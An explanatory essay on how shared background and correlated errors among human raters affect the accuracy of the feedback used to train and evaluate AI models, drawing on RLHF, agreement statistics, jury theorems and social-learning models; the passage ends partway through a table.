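# When Shared Background Helps or Hurts Groups of People Judging AI Outputs

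## The people who judge AI outputs, and what they can have in common

Developers train and test AI models using human feedback, which consists of people's judgments about the models' outputs. The people who score, compare or label the outputs are called raters, and the rater pool is everyone a developer could choose as a rater for a given task. Raters often have a lot in common. They may come from the same country, hold the same degree, read the same news or work from the same instructions, and this shared background can make their combined judgment better or worse.

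Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and so has a commercial reason to criticise free ones, published an example in which a visitor voted for the wrong answer. That answer said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, while the other correctly explained that they differ. (The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one 117.) Surge AI suggests that the visitor chose the wrong answer because it looked more confident, which is plausible but a guess.

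Suppose five raters see the same two answers and all prefer the wrong one. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had worked out the areas separately. But if all five skipped the arithmetic and judged the answers by their tone, the last four votes add almost nothing to the first, because they repeat the same mistake.

### How the judgments reach a model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further to answer questions in a way people find useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe. Developers start by training the model on example questions and answers until it replies in that format. Next, they show raters two or more replies to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. They use these records, called preference data, to train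 a second model, the reward model, which scores a reply to a given prompt with a single number. Finally, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The usual bridge from votes to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests. If reply A has the score $r_A$ and reply B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

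$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1.39 gives the higher-scored answer an 80% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For the cake-pan pair alone, if four raters out of five prefer the wrong answer, the best fit is a gap of about 1.39 in favour of that answer. If all five prefer it, a wider gap always fits better, so the gap keeps growing until other data or a deliberate limit on the training stops it. A unanimous mistake therefore affects the scores more than a contested one, and the record doesn't show whether the raters did the calculation or only glanced at the answers. A developer may also aggregate the votes before training, by majority or by averaging. This would turn the five votes into one record, which would still favour the wrong answer here.

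Lambert also cautions that the reply a rater votes for is only the better of those on the screen, all of which may be false. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns against treating preference data like the answer key of a mathematics dataset, because raters judge under instructions and time pressure, and within a culture.

Some training doesn't need human raters. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly. AI models also now supply part of the preference data. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, but Google's (2026) summary of the data behind its Gemini models lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training.

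Raters also do work other than comparisons. For safety training, they label single replies as harmful or harmless, or judge them against a written rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites a DeepMind project whose raters looked for breaches of rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Red teams, whom developers ask to find harmful or faulty behaviour before or after release, write their own prompts and examine the replies. Other raters grade finished models. Their grades determine which model looks best or whether a model looks ready, but don't change the model itself.

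### Three tasks, and what counts as doing them well

A checkable question has a correct answer that someone can establish independently of the raters. Arena published examples of what it considers checkable when it added a ranking for factual accuracy in July 2026. It counts the claim that the current US president is 82 years old as checkable, whether or not it is true, but not the claim that the president is doing a good job. On checkable questions, good judgment means accuracy, the share of items on which a rater or a group's combined verdict is right.

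In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) set up a task of this kind at Google DeepMind. They asked raters to research whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini replies was accurate, and counted a rating as correct if it matched a reference label. Other, high-quality human raters supplied the reference labels, so "independently of the raters" here means independently of the people being tested, not of human judgment altogether.

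Value questions are ones on which informed people can disagree without any of them being wrong. Lambert prints two short poems about a goldfish and asks which is better. Another example is how offensive a joke is. Results on such questions should be judged on how faithfully they represent what the relevant people think, including how they divide, not on accuracy. If 60% of them find the joke offensive and 40% do not, the result should show that split. A majority vote would record only "offensive" and leave out the 40%.

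Someone still has to decide who the relevant people are, and Coyne argues that developers rarely make this explicit. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may then overrule them at will. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public that decides how the system should behave. The role affects whether shared background helps or hurts. A company that wants to extend its own taste has good reason to pick raters who resemble its designers, but a panel chosen that way would not represent the public.

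Rewording a question can also change it from one kind to the other. "Is this reply offensive?" is a value question, but "Would most adults in Brazil find this reply offensive?" has a correct answer, which a large enough survey could establish.

Red teams search for rare faults, so they are measured by coverage, meaning how many of the faults that matter the team finds in total. Five testers who each find four faults have found twenty if their lists do not overlap, but only four if the lists are identical. Coyne similarly argues that often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a system's behaviour will hurt them, so raters need to differ widely if their judgments are to capture a wide range of harms. Coyne calls such a pool diverse, as distinct from a representative pool, whose make-up roughly matches that of the population. The two aims can conflict, because a group that makes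 up 1% of the population would get no seat in a proportional team of ten, even if its members were the only people likely to notice a certain fault.

Actual rating work mixes these tasks. A rater who picks the better of two medical answers judges both their truth and their manner in a single choice. A red team that finds a strange output must still decide whether it is a fault, and depending on the output, that is either a checkable question or a question of values. Coyne mainly recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and choosing and combining raters differently for each.

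### What raters can share

Raters can share a demographic group (age, sex, nationality and so on), professional training, beliefs, sources of information, instructions or tools. On the cake pan question, two raters may both choose the wrong answer because neither learned any geometry beyond school, or because they consulted the same mistaken web page. Their instructions may have told them to favour answers that sound confident, or both may have pasted the question into the same chatbot. In each case, the two raters could differ in age, country and political opinions.

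Similarity in one respect is thus weak evidence of similarity in another, so calling a pool of raters diverse conveys little without specifying how they differ. Sociologists have long made a similar distinction in studying friendship. *What makes people bond?* (2016), a study of Facebook users, separates status (characteristics such as race, sex, age, religion, education and occupation) from values (attitudes and beliefs). Two nurses of the same age from the same town share several status characteristics but may disagree about which jokes are cruel. A retired farmer in Kenya and a student in Poland may have no demographic traits in common, yet if they follow the same instructions and use the same search engine, they may well make the same mistake on a question of fact.

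### Judging alone and judging together

Many raters never meet. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters recruited online worked independently, and the researchers took the most common rating for each sentence. Other groups deliberate, discussing a case before they reach a joint decision, as a jury does. Some arrangements fall in between. Coyne quotes OpenAI researchers who answered their raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so raters who voted separately could have read the same answers beforehand.

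Discussion could help or harm the five raters with the cake pan. One of them may remember how to work out the area of a circle and correct the other four. It's equally possible that the other four are confident and talk that rater out of the correct method, which would leave the five votes carrying less information than they did before the discussion.

Once raters talk, it matters who talks to whom. People tend to associate with others like themselves, a tendency that Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton named homophily in 1954 and that is easily confused with similarity itself. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) divides the causes of homophily into exposure, since people mix with whoever is around them, and choice among the people they could mix with. Suppose a pool has 80 engineers and 20 nurses. If everyone talks to colleagues at random, about 80% of an engineer's conversations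 will be with other engineers, because engineers make up most of the pool. *A spatial model for social networks* calls this baseline homophily. If the figure is 95% even though everyone can easily reach everyone else, the engineers are choosing to talk to one another.

Homophily depends on who interacts with whom, so raters who never communicate show none, however alike they are, while a very mixed pool can show a lot if its members split into cliques of similar people. *Semantic homophily in online communication* (2016) points out that people who are already in contact also tend to become alike, so a group of like-minded raters may have started out with quite different views.

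### Agreement and accuracy

Developers seldom have an answer key for every item. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) remark in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if developers had one, they would not need the raters. But if several people rate each item, developers can always compute how often the raters agree. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets out the usual reasoning that raters who agree consistently seem to understand the guidelines in the same way and should therefore apply them consistently.

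That is a good reason to expect the labels to be consistent, but not a good reason to expect them to be correct. Harvey and colleagues describe this difference with two terms from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. If raters all misread a concept, start from the same false assumption or resolve an ambiguous instruction in the same way, their labels will be reliable but invalid.

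The standard statistics of agreement do not remove this problem. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for two raters as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates but chose independently of the other. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, values above 0.8 indicate strong agreement.

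Two raters who always choose the more confident of two answers will agree on every item, so their kappa is 1. If the confident answer is correct 70% of the time, they are right on 70% of items. Two other raters who research each item and are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on 82% of items (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If the first and second answers are correct equally often, chance agreement is 50% and the second pair's kappa is 0.64, so a developer who kept the pair with the higher kappa would keep the less accurate raters.

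If two raters are each right on 90% of questions with two possible answers, they can disagree on at most 20%, so high accuracy guarantees a fair amount of agreement. The reverse does not hold, because raters can agree on wrong answers. Low agreement on a checkable question does show that something is wrong, but Harvey and colleagues stress that the cause may be unclear instructions or an item with too little information, rather than careless raters. On value questions, low agreement does not necessarily indicate a problem. Coyne considers agreement scores inappropriate when the aim is to represent a population, because raters should disagree where the population does.

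Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, give the example that most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, although the capital is Harrisburg. The majority probably reason from one fact that nearly everyone knows, that Philadelphia is a large and historically important city in the state, while the minority probably know a second fact. A vote count includes the shared fact once for every person who holds it, although it is only one piece of evidence. Kappa doesn't correct for this because it adjusts only for agreement by chance. The value of a group's verdict depends on how often its members are wrong on the same items, which statisticians express as the correlation of their errors.

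## What probability theory says about shared errors

The simplest case is a group whose members' errors are unrelated. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved a result about such groups, now known as the jury theorem. It applies to a group that decides by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same individual accuracy $p$ (the probability of answering correctly when judging alone) and that $p$ is above one half. He also assumed that the voters are independent, so that discovering one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that another voter made one. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

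With an odd number $n$ of voters there are no ties. The probability of a correct majority is then the total probability of all outcomes in which more than half the voters are right, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, write in essence as

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right on about 84% of items. That total combines the items on which exactly three raters are right (30.9%), exactly four (36.0%) and all five (16.8%). With three such raters, the majority would be right on 78% of items, and with eleven, on 92%.

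Adding two raters to a panel of three changes the verdict only when the first three split two to one and both new raters side with the minority. The new raters overturn a wrong majority on 9.3% of items and a right one on 4.0%, so a panel of five is 5.3 percentage points more accurate than a panel of three. If each rater's accuracy were one half, the gains and losses would cancel, and if it were lower, adding raters would make the panel less accurate.

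### When most of the pool is wrong

Five independent raters who are each right only 30% of the time produce a correct majority on 16% of items, and eleven such raters do so on only 8%. Most people get the question about Philadelphia wrong, so asking more of them likewise makes the wrong answer more likely to win a majority.

A good average can hide such items. Suppose each rater in a pool is right 80% of the time on five items out of six, but only 20% of the time on the sixth, where a wrong answer is tempting. Their average accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote of five raters gets 79% of items right, compared with 84% if each rater independently had a 70% chance of being right on every item. With thousands of raters from this pool, the majority would be right on nearly all the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all those with a tempting wrong answer. Its total would be 83%, still slightly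 below that of five independent raters.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind. They let each person's accuracy vary with the circumstances of the question, and assumed only that it exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by the same margin. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but they don't become infallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither.

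The assumption that raters are right more than half the time also needs evidence. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, considered voters whose accuracies are unknown and vary independently around an average of one half. The probability that a growing crowd of such voters becomes reliably right is zero. That assumption about accuracy is too pessimistic for raters who have passed a qualifying test, since their results are evidence of competence. But a test made of ordinary items provides little evidence of how accurate raters are on items where a wrong answer is tempting.

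### How people who never meet come to err together

The raters in the six-item example don't influence one another, and on any single item their errors are independent. Across the whole list, though, their errors are correlated. A rater who makes a mistake has probably met a tempting item, on which the others will probably go wrong too. Two independent raters would both be right on 49% of items (0.7 × 0.7), while two raters from this pool are both right on 54%. The error correlation $r$ puts this excess on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means always right or wrong together:

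$$r = \frac{P(\text{both right}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Here it is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 0.24.

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the point with a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to confer. If published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same wrong forecast. A shared theoretical assumption could have the same effect, and so could weather that gives them all headaches. Secret ballots and separate rooms stop people from influencing one another, but they don't remove these common causes.

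*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses voters who each copy the same source with probability $\pi$ and otherwise judge for themselves. If the source is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two voters' errors is $\pi^2$. For example, if raters each followed the same chatbot on a random half of their items, and it was as accurate as they were, their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 even if they had nothing else in common.

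### The effective number of raters

How much is a correlated panel worth? One way to answer is to find the number of independent raters who would carry as much information. Let $X_i$ be 1 if rater $i$ is right on an item and 0 otherwise. Each $X_i$ has variance $v = p(1-p)$, and if every pair of raters has the same correlation $r$, each pair has covariance $rv$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so

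$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1 + \dots + X_n) = nv + n(n-1)rv = nv\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the share of raters who are right, which is $\frac{v}{n}[1+(n-1)r]$. For $m$ independent raters it would be $v/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies this formula to teams of AI agents and credits it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$ but never exceeds it.

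| Raters | $r = 0.05$ | $r = 0.20$ | $r = 0.40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Ceiling | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

When raters' errors have a correlation of 0.40, going from three raters to a hundred adds about 0.8 of an effective rater. A developer with only five raters would gain slightly more by reducing the correlation from 0.40 to 0.20. Whether the developer can do this depends on what causes the correlation and how large it is among actual human and AI raters.

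The formula is exact for the precision of averages and shares, so it also applies to measuring how opinion divides on value questions, where $r$ is how alike people's opinions are. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a country's adults find a joke offensive, and recruits 1,000 people in 20 towns, 50 from each. If opinions have a correlation of 0.05 within a town and none between towns, each group of 50 gives as much precision as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 14.5, independent respondents. The whole sample is then as precise as about 290. If the developer picked the towns at random, similarity only makes the estimate less precise. But if all 20 towns lie in a region with unusual views, the estimate will also be biased, and recruiting more people from the same towns will not reduce that bias.

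### Why majority votes are harder

The effective number is only an approximation for majority votes. Zhang (2026) points out in *Unanimously Bullish* that even with three voters, the accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine how often the majority is right, because that also depends on how often all three are right at once.

The majority's accuracy can vary widely even when individual accuracy and pairwise correlation are fixed. Take three raters who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20 between each pair, which gives an effective number of 2.1. In one pattern, either all three are wrong together or at most one is, and the majority is right on 87% of items. In another, two raters are often wrong together but never all three, and the majority is right on only 60%. Three independent raters would score 78%, so correlated raters can do better than independent ones.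 This happens because two wrong votes are enough to make the majority wrong. If the third rater is wrong on the same item, that mistake does no further harm, whereas on another item it might have tipped the vote.

Krishna Ladha, a political scientist, showed in 1992 how much one can nevertheless guarantee from the pairwise correlations alone. Arrhenius and Markström restate the result for voters with differing accuracies and correlations. If all the accuracies and all the correlations are equal, it simplifies to

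$$P_n \ge \frac{(p - \frac{1}{2})^2}{(p - \frac{1}{2})^2 + p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}$$

The guarantee therefore depends on panel size only through the effective number. It is conservative. For an accuracy of 70% and an effective number of 5, it is only 49%, although five independent raters reach 84%. With an effective number of 100, it rises to 95%.

Ladha's result matters mainly for large groups. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, summarizes it as showing that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups holds without perfect independence if the average correlation between voters is small enough. By the formula, if the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the group grows, the effective number can grow without limit and the guarantee approaches 1. Negative correlations, where one person tends to be right when another is wrong, improve the guarantee further.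 Arrhenius and Markström ask whether selecting jurors with different basic moral outlooks could produce negative correlations, but leave the question open.

If the correlation stays fixed above zero, Ladha's guarantee stays below 1, but the majority's actual accuracy may still approach 1. Suppose again that raters are right 70% of the time on their own, and that they copy an equally accurate source on 20% of items. The correlation is 0.04 and the effective number can't exceed 25. Yet when the source is wrong, each rater is still right with probability 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so a large enough crowd will almost always outvote the source's mistake. If they copy it half the time, that probability falls to 35%. A large crowd then repeats the source's answer and is right 70% of the time, like a single rater. Large crowds stop outvoting the source's mistakes once raters copy it on more than two-sevenths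 of items, or about 29%.

A developer who knows which raters share a source can recover some of the lost accuracy by counting votes differently. Pivato cites Guillermo Owen's 1986 argument that when correlated voters fall into groups, a two-stage vote like an electoral college can be more reliable than a direct one. Suppose five of seven raters always copy the same chatbot, the other two judge independently, and everyone, including the chatbot, is right 70% of the time. In a direct vote the five always win, so the panel is right 70% of the time. Counting the five as one vote gives the panel three independent votes and raises its accuracy to 78%.

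### A pool that is alike against a pool that is mixed

In the examples so far, similarity has mostly hurt the group, because the raters' errors became more correlated while individual accuracy stayed the same. But raters who take the same good course may all become more accurate and also pick up the same blind spots. The course then helps the group only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the harm from the added correlation.

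Zhang sets out a standard model that can be used to compare the two. For each item, chance picks a common accuracy for the whole pool from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers between 0 and 1. Given that accuracy, the raters vote independently. A Beta distribution has two parameters, and choosing

$$a = \frac{p(1-r)}{r}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{r}$$

makes the average accuracy $p$ and the correlation $r$. For three raters, the majority is right with probability

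$$M = \frac{p\,[p + r(1-p)]\,[3 - 2p + r(2p-1)]}{1 + r}$$

Let pool A be mixed, with an accuracy of 0.65 and a correlation of 0.05. Let pool B be alike and well trained, with an accuracy of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.40. The formula gives 70.9% for three raters from pool A and 77.4% for three from pool B. Larger panels follow from the same model:

| Raters per item | Pool A (mixed) | Pool B (alike, trained) |
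|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| 7 | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| 11 | 80.1% | 79.1% |
| Unlimited | 91.1% | 80.0% |

Pool B's majority is more accurate with up to nine raters, and pool A's with eleven or more. With an unlimited number of raters, the majority is right on all items where the common accuracy is above one half and wrong on those where it is below. It is below one half on 20% of items in pool B, but only 9% in pool A. Pool B's raters tend to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so the majority of an unlimited number of them is only five points more accurate than a single rater. This matches a result that Pivato reports from Sven Berg and Ladha for a model of contagious opinions, in which each vote makes the same vote more likely from the next person. Votes in that model follow the same pattern as in the Beta model,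 and a group does better than one person but never becomes infallible.

The crossing point depends heavily on these invented numbers. If pool B had a correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.40, three of its raters would reach 80.0%, and it would still lead with seventeen raters, by 85.5% to 82.9%. Pool A would eventually overtake it, because pool B's limit would be 87.5%. A developer who buys three ratings per item therefore has good reason to prefer trained raters even if they think alike, while one who collects hundreds has good reason to look for a mixed pool. The model leaves out differences between raters in the same pool and the option of combining the two pools.

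It also assumes that extra raters don't take time away from the existing ones. Arrhenius and Markström consider a fixed amount of study time that can go to one person or be split among several. Each person's accuracy starts at 50% and rises steadily as they study the question. If one rater would reach 80% with all the time, three raters with a third of it each would reach 60%, and their majority vote would be only 65% accurate. In this model, three people do better than one only if each learns more than twice as fast as a person working alone, for instance because they pool what they know.

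When raters differ in accuracy, a simple majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater alone. Romaniega Sancho gives an example with two independent voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong voter. If each strong voter's vote counts three times as much as a weak one's, the group reaches 92.7%, because the weaker voters now matter only when the two strong ones disagree. For independent voters the best weight is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the voter's chance of being right, so someone who is right half the time gets no weight. To use such weights, a developer needs a reasonable estimate of each rater's accuracy.

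Juries whose members differ in accuracy can also seem to benefit from variety when they don't. Arrhenius and Markström compare three jurors who are each right 70% of the time with three who are right 100%, 100% and 10% of the time. Both juries average 70%, but the second always reaches the correct verdict. Arrhenius and Markström attribute this to the two perfect jurors and point out that the third contributes nothing.

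### Averages of numerical estimates

Raters often give numbers instead of votes, and a different piece of mathematics then comes up in arguments for variety. Suppose 60% of the claims in a long AI answer are accurate, and three raters estimate the figure at 50, 58 and 75. Their average is 61, which is off by only 1. For estimates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$ and a true value $t$, it is always the case that

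$$(\bar{x} - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Each person's error $x_i - t$ is the sum of $(x_i - \bar{x})$ and $(\bar{x} - t)$. When we square this sum and average over everyone, the cross terms cancel because deviations from an average add up to zero. In the example, the squared errors are 100, 4 and 225, which average 109.7. Subtracting the variance of 108.7 leaves 1, the squared error of the average.

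Scott Page, a social scientist who writes about group problem-solving, popularised this identity as the "diversity prediction theorem". It implies that the squared error of the group's average estimate can't exceed the average squared error of its members. Although the variance has a minus sign, a developer who adds people with more varied estimates doesn't necessarily reduce the error, because changing the estimates changes both terms on the right. If the 75 were 90 instead, the variance would rise from 108.7 to 298.7, but the average squared error would rise even more, from 109.7 to 334.7, and the squared error of the average would go from 1 to 36. If all three raters answered 60, both the variance and the error would be zero.

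Similar estimates can also be badly wrong. If the true value is 60 and the raters say 68, 70 and 72, their variance is only 2.7, but the squared error of their average is 100. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but leaves the error that all the raters share. Adding a rater with a different view therefore helps if that rater's error offsets the others' error, as a low estimate would here, but a different view alone is not enough.

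### Does diversity trump ability?

The best-known mathematical claim in favour of varied groups concerns searching for a solution, not voting. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Lu Hong and Scott Page, 2004) models agents searching for the best of a finite set of solutions. Each agent has a method for moving from one solution to a better one and stops when the method finds no improvement. In a group, each agent continues from where the previous one got stuck. Hong and Page assumed that no agent always finds the best solution alone, but that for every solution short of the best, some agent can improve on it. They proved that, if the pool of agents is large enough, a sufficiently large group picked at random from it will outperform an equally large group of its individually best members. The random group has enough different methods to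 get past every sticking point, whereas the best members all use the same method and get stuck in the same places. Random groups also had an advantage in Hong and Page's computer simulations.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is trivial once its assumptions are spelled out. The group of "best" agents consists of copies of one agent, who by assumption sometimes fails, while the random group includes everyone needed to succeed. Thompson also argued that the random groups succeeded in the simulations because of randomness itself, which often helps computer searches, and that the work had no implications for groups of people.

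Daniel Singer (2019) replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that the variety of methods does explain the simulated result, if one measures that variety suitably. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the result depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page had assigned values to solutions at random, so an agent's skill on one problem hardly carried over to another. On more orderly problems, where expertise does carry over, groups of the best agents could outperform randomly chosen groups.

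Thompson is right that the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions, but that doesn't make the theorem false. It describes one way a group of excellent, similar people can fail, but not how often real groups fail that way. It also applies poorly to raters who vote on answers. Hong and Page's agents all recognise a better solution as soon as one of them finds it, whereas raters are needed because it is unclear which answer is better. The theorem fits a red team looking for rare faults more closely, because one tester's discovery is enough if the others can recognise it as a fault.

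## Models of groups whose members talk to each other

The formulas for correlated errors take the correlation as given. When raters talk, the conversation changes how often they are wrong together, and it can change how often each is right. Researchers study this with two overlapping families of models. In an opinion-dynamics model, each simulated person holds an opinion, often a number between 0 and 1, and a rule specifies how it changes after contact with others. In a social-learning model, people want to find the best of several options and draw conclusions from what others do or say. Researchers solve some of these models mathematically and run others as agent-based simulations, in which a computer plays out the conversations thousands of times with different random draws.

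Such models establish what follows from a set of assumptions. They can show that a common intuition, such as the idea that more contact always helps, is wrong in some cases, and they can reveal a mechanism nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can also rerun the same discussion with less contact and check the outcome against a known answer, which is rarely possible with real people. But a model can't show whether its assumptions about people are true, or how large an effect would be among real raters.

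### How long agreement takes

One of the simplest rules is averaging. Golub and Jackson (2012), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, study people who hold beliefs between 0 and 1 and in every round replace them with the average of their contacts' beliefs from the round before. In the version with $m$ equal-sized groups, two members of the same group are in contact with probability $p_s$, and two members of different groups with probability $p_d$. Golub and Jackson measure homophily as

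$$h = \frac{p_s - p_d}{p_s + (m-1)\,p_d}$$

This is 0 if people ignore group membership and 1 if they have no contacts outside their own group. In a large population of $n$ people, the number of rounds until beliefs nearly agree is about

$$\frac{\log n}{\log(1/h)}$$

and the true figure lies within a factor of two of this estimate. Take a population of 1,000 in two equal groups. If 75% of people's contacts belong to their own group, $h$ is 0.5 and agreement takes about 10 rounds. If 95% do, $h$ is 0.9 and it takes about 66.

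Having more contacts doesn't speed up agreement if the mix of professions stays the same. An engineer whose contacts are 19 engineers and 1 nurse gives nurses' opinions 5% of the weight, and so does an engineer with 190 engineers and 10 nurses. Each group soon agrees internally, and most of the remaining time goes into closing the gap between them.

The delay matters if the group has to decide before the talking is over. Golub and Jackson describe a population that would vote correctly with no discussion, wrongly after a little, and correctly again after a lot. Suppose a majority group has 60 members, a minority group has 40, and each person has one clue to the answer of a yes-or-no question. The clues are correct for 25 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, so an immediate vote is right by 55 to 45. After a few rounds of talk, mostly within the groups, nearly everyone in the majority group has adopted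 that group's average view, which is wrong, and the vote is wrong by 60 to 40. After many more rounds, all beliefs approach the overall average and everyone votes correctly.

Averaging suits opinions that people adjust gradually, but a decisive fact can spread differently. If hearing the fact once is enough to convince someone, as may be true of the formula for the area of a circle, how fast it spreads depends on how many contacts people have, and homophily makes no difference.

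### Seeing few people or many

Homophily can also affect whether people ever find the right answer, and two models differ on when it helps. Lobel and Sadler (2016), in *Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning*, find that homophily helps when each person observes few others and can hurt when each observes many. Aybas and Jackson (2026), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily*, find the reverse.

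In Lobel and Sadler's model, people choose one after another between two options, one of which is objectively better. Each person has a private clue and sees what some earlier people chose, but not their clues or reasons. Each also leans towards one option as a matter of taste, represented by a threshold between 0 and 1. Someone with a threshold of 0.8 picks option 1 only if it is more than 80% likely to be the better one.

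People's choices reflect their tastes as well as their evidence, which makes the evidence harder for others to infer. Lobel and Sadler give the example of a diner who prefers Japanese food and picks an Italian restaurant only on strong evidence that it is better. Suppose the diner has such evidence 30% of the time when the Italian restaurant is better and 5% of the time when it isn't. An onlooker who initially thinks the two restaurants are equally likely to be better should become 86% confident that the Italian one is better if the diner enters it. If the diner enters the Japanese one, the onlooker's confidence in the Italian one should fall only from 50% to 42%.

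People who observe few others learn by improving on the choices they see. Someone who shares a neighbour's taste can copy that neighbour unless their own clue is strong enough to justify a different choice, which makes them right slightly more often than the neighbour. These gains add up along a chain of people. When tastes differ, copying is less accurate, and a person's own clue may not make up for the loss. In one of Lobel and Sadler's examples, each person sees only the choice just before theirs, and the thresholds alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. However long the chain, each person chooses wrongly at least a quarter of the time in one of the two possible states of the world, even though some clues are extremely strong. If people can instead find neighbours with nearly the same taste, the gains add up again and errors eventually disappear.

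People who observe many others can end up herding. If everyone has the same taste and no clue is very strong, a run of identical early choices can outweigh the next person's clue. From then on everyone copies, so later choices add no information, and the group may stay with the wrong option for good. Varied tastes prevent this because eventually someone's taste roughly cancels the influence of the earlier choices, and that person's choice depends on their own clue. Two groups that sort themselves by taste and never observe each other can therefore both get stuck. They can escape if people in each group keep seeing new choices from the other group now and then, although learning may be very slow if such contact is rare.

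In Aybas and Jackson's model, one option is safe, like taking a minimum-wage job, and the other is a gamble of unknown value, like going to university. The gamble has the same value for everyone, but it costs some people nothing and others a lot. Before choosing, each person sees the costs and choices of $d$ friends from the previous generation, and whether the gamble was worth it for those who took it. People with no cost always gamble and never lose by it, so others learn nothing from watching them. A person can learn that the gamble is worth taking only from high-cost friends who took it.

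Aybas and Jackson work through a case with two groups, greens and blues. High-cost blues take the gamble unless they learn that it is bad. High-cost greens have too high a cost to gamble blindly, so they do so only after seeing a high-cost friend succeed. Suppose the gamble is in fact good. Let $\pi_g$ and $\pi_b$ be the shares of greens and blues who have high costs, and let $s$ be the probability that a green's friend is also green. The share $g$ of high-cost greens who take the gamble settles where

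$$g = 1 - \left(1 - [\,s\,\pi_g\,g + (1-s)\,\pi_b\,]\right)^d$$

The square bracket is the chance that a given friend has a high cost and took the gamble. One minus that chance, raised to the power $d$, is the probability that none of the friends did, in which case the person plays safe. If 60% of greens and 30% of blues have high costs, the equation gives these shares of high-cost greens who take the gamble:

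| Friends observed | Half of friends are green | 90% of friends are green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 7% |
| 2 | 52% | 54% |
| 3 | 76% | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 98% |

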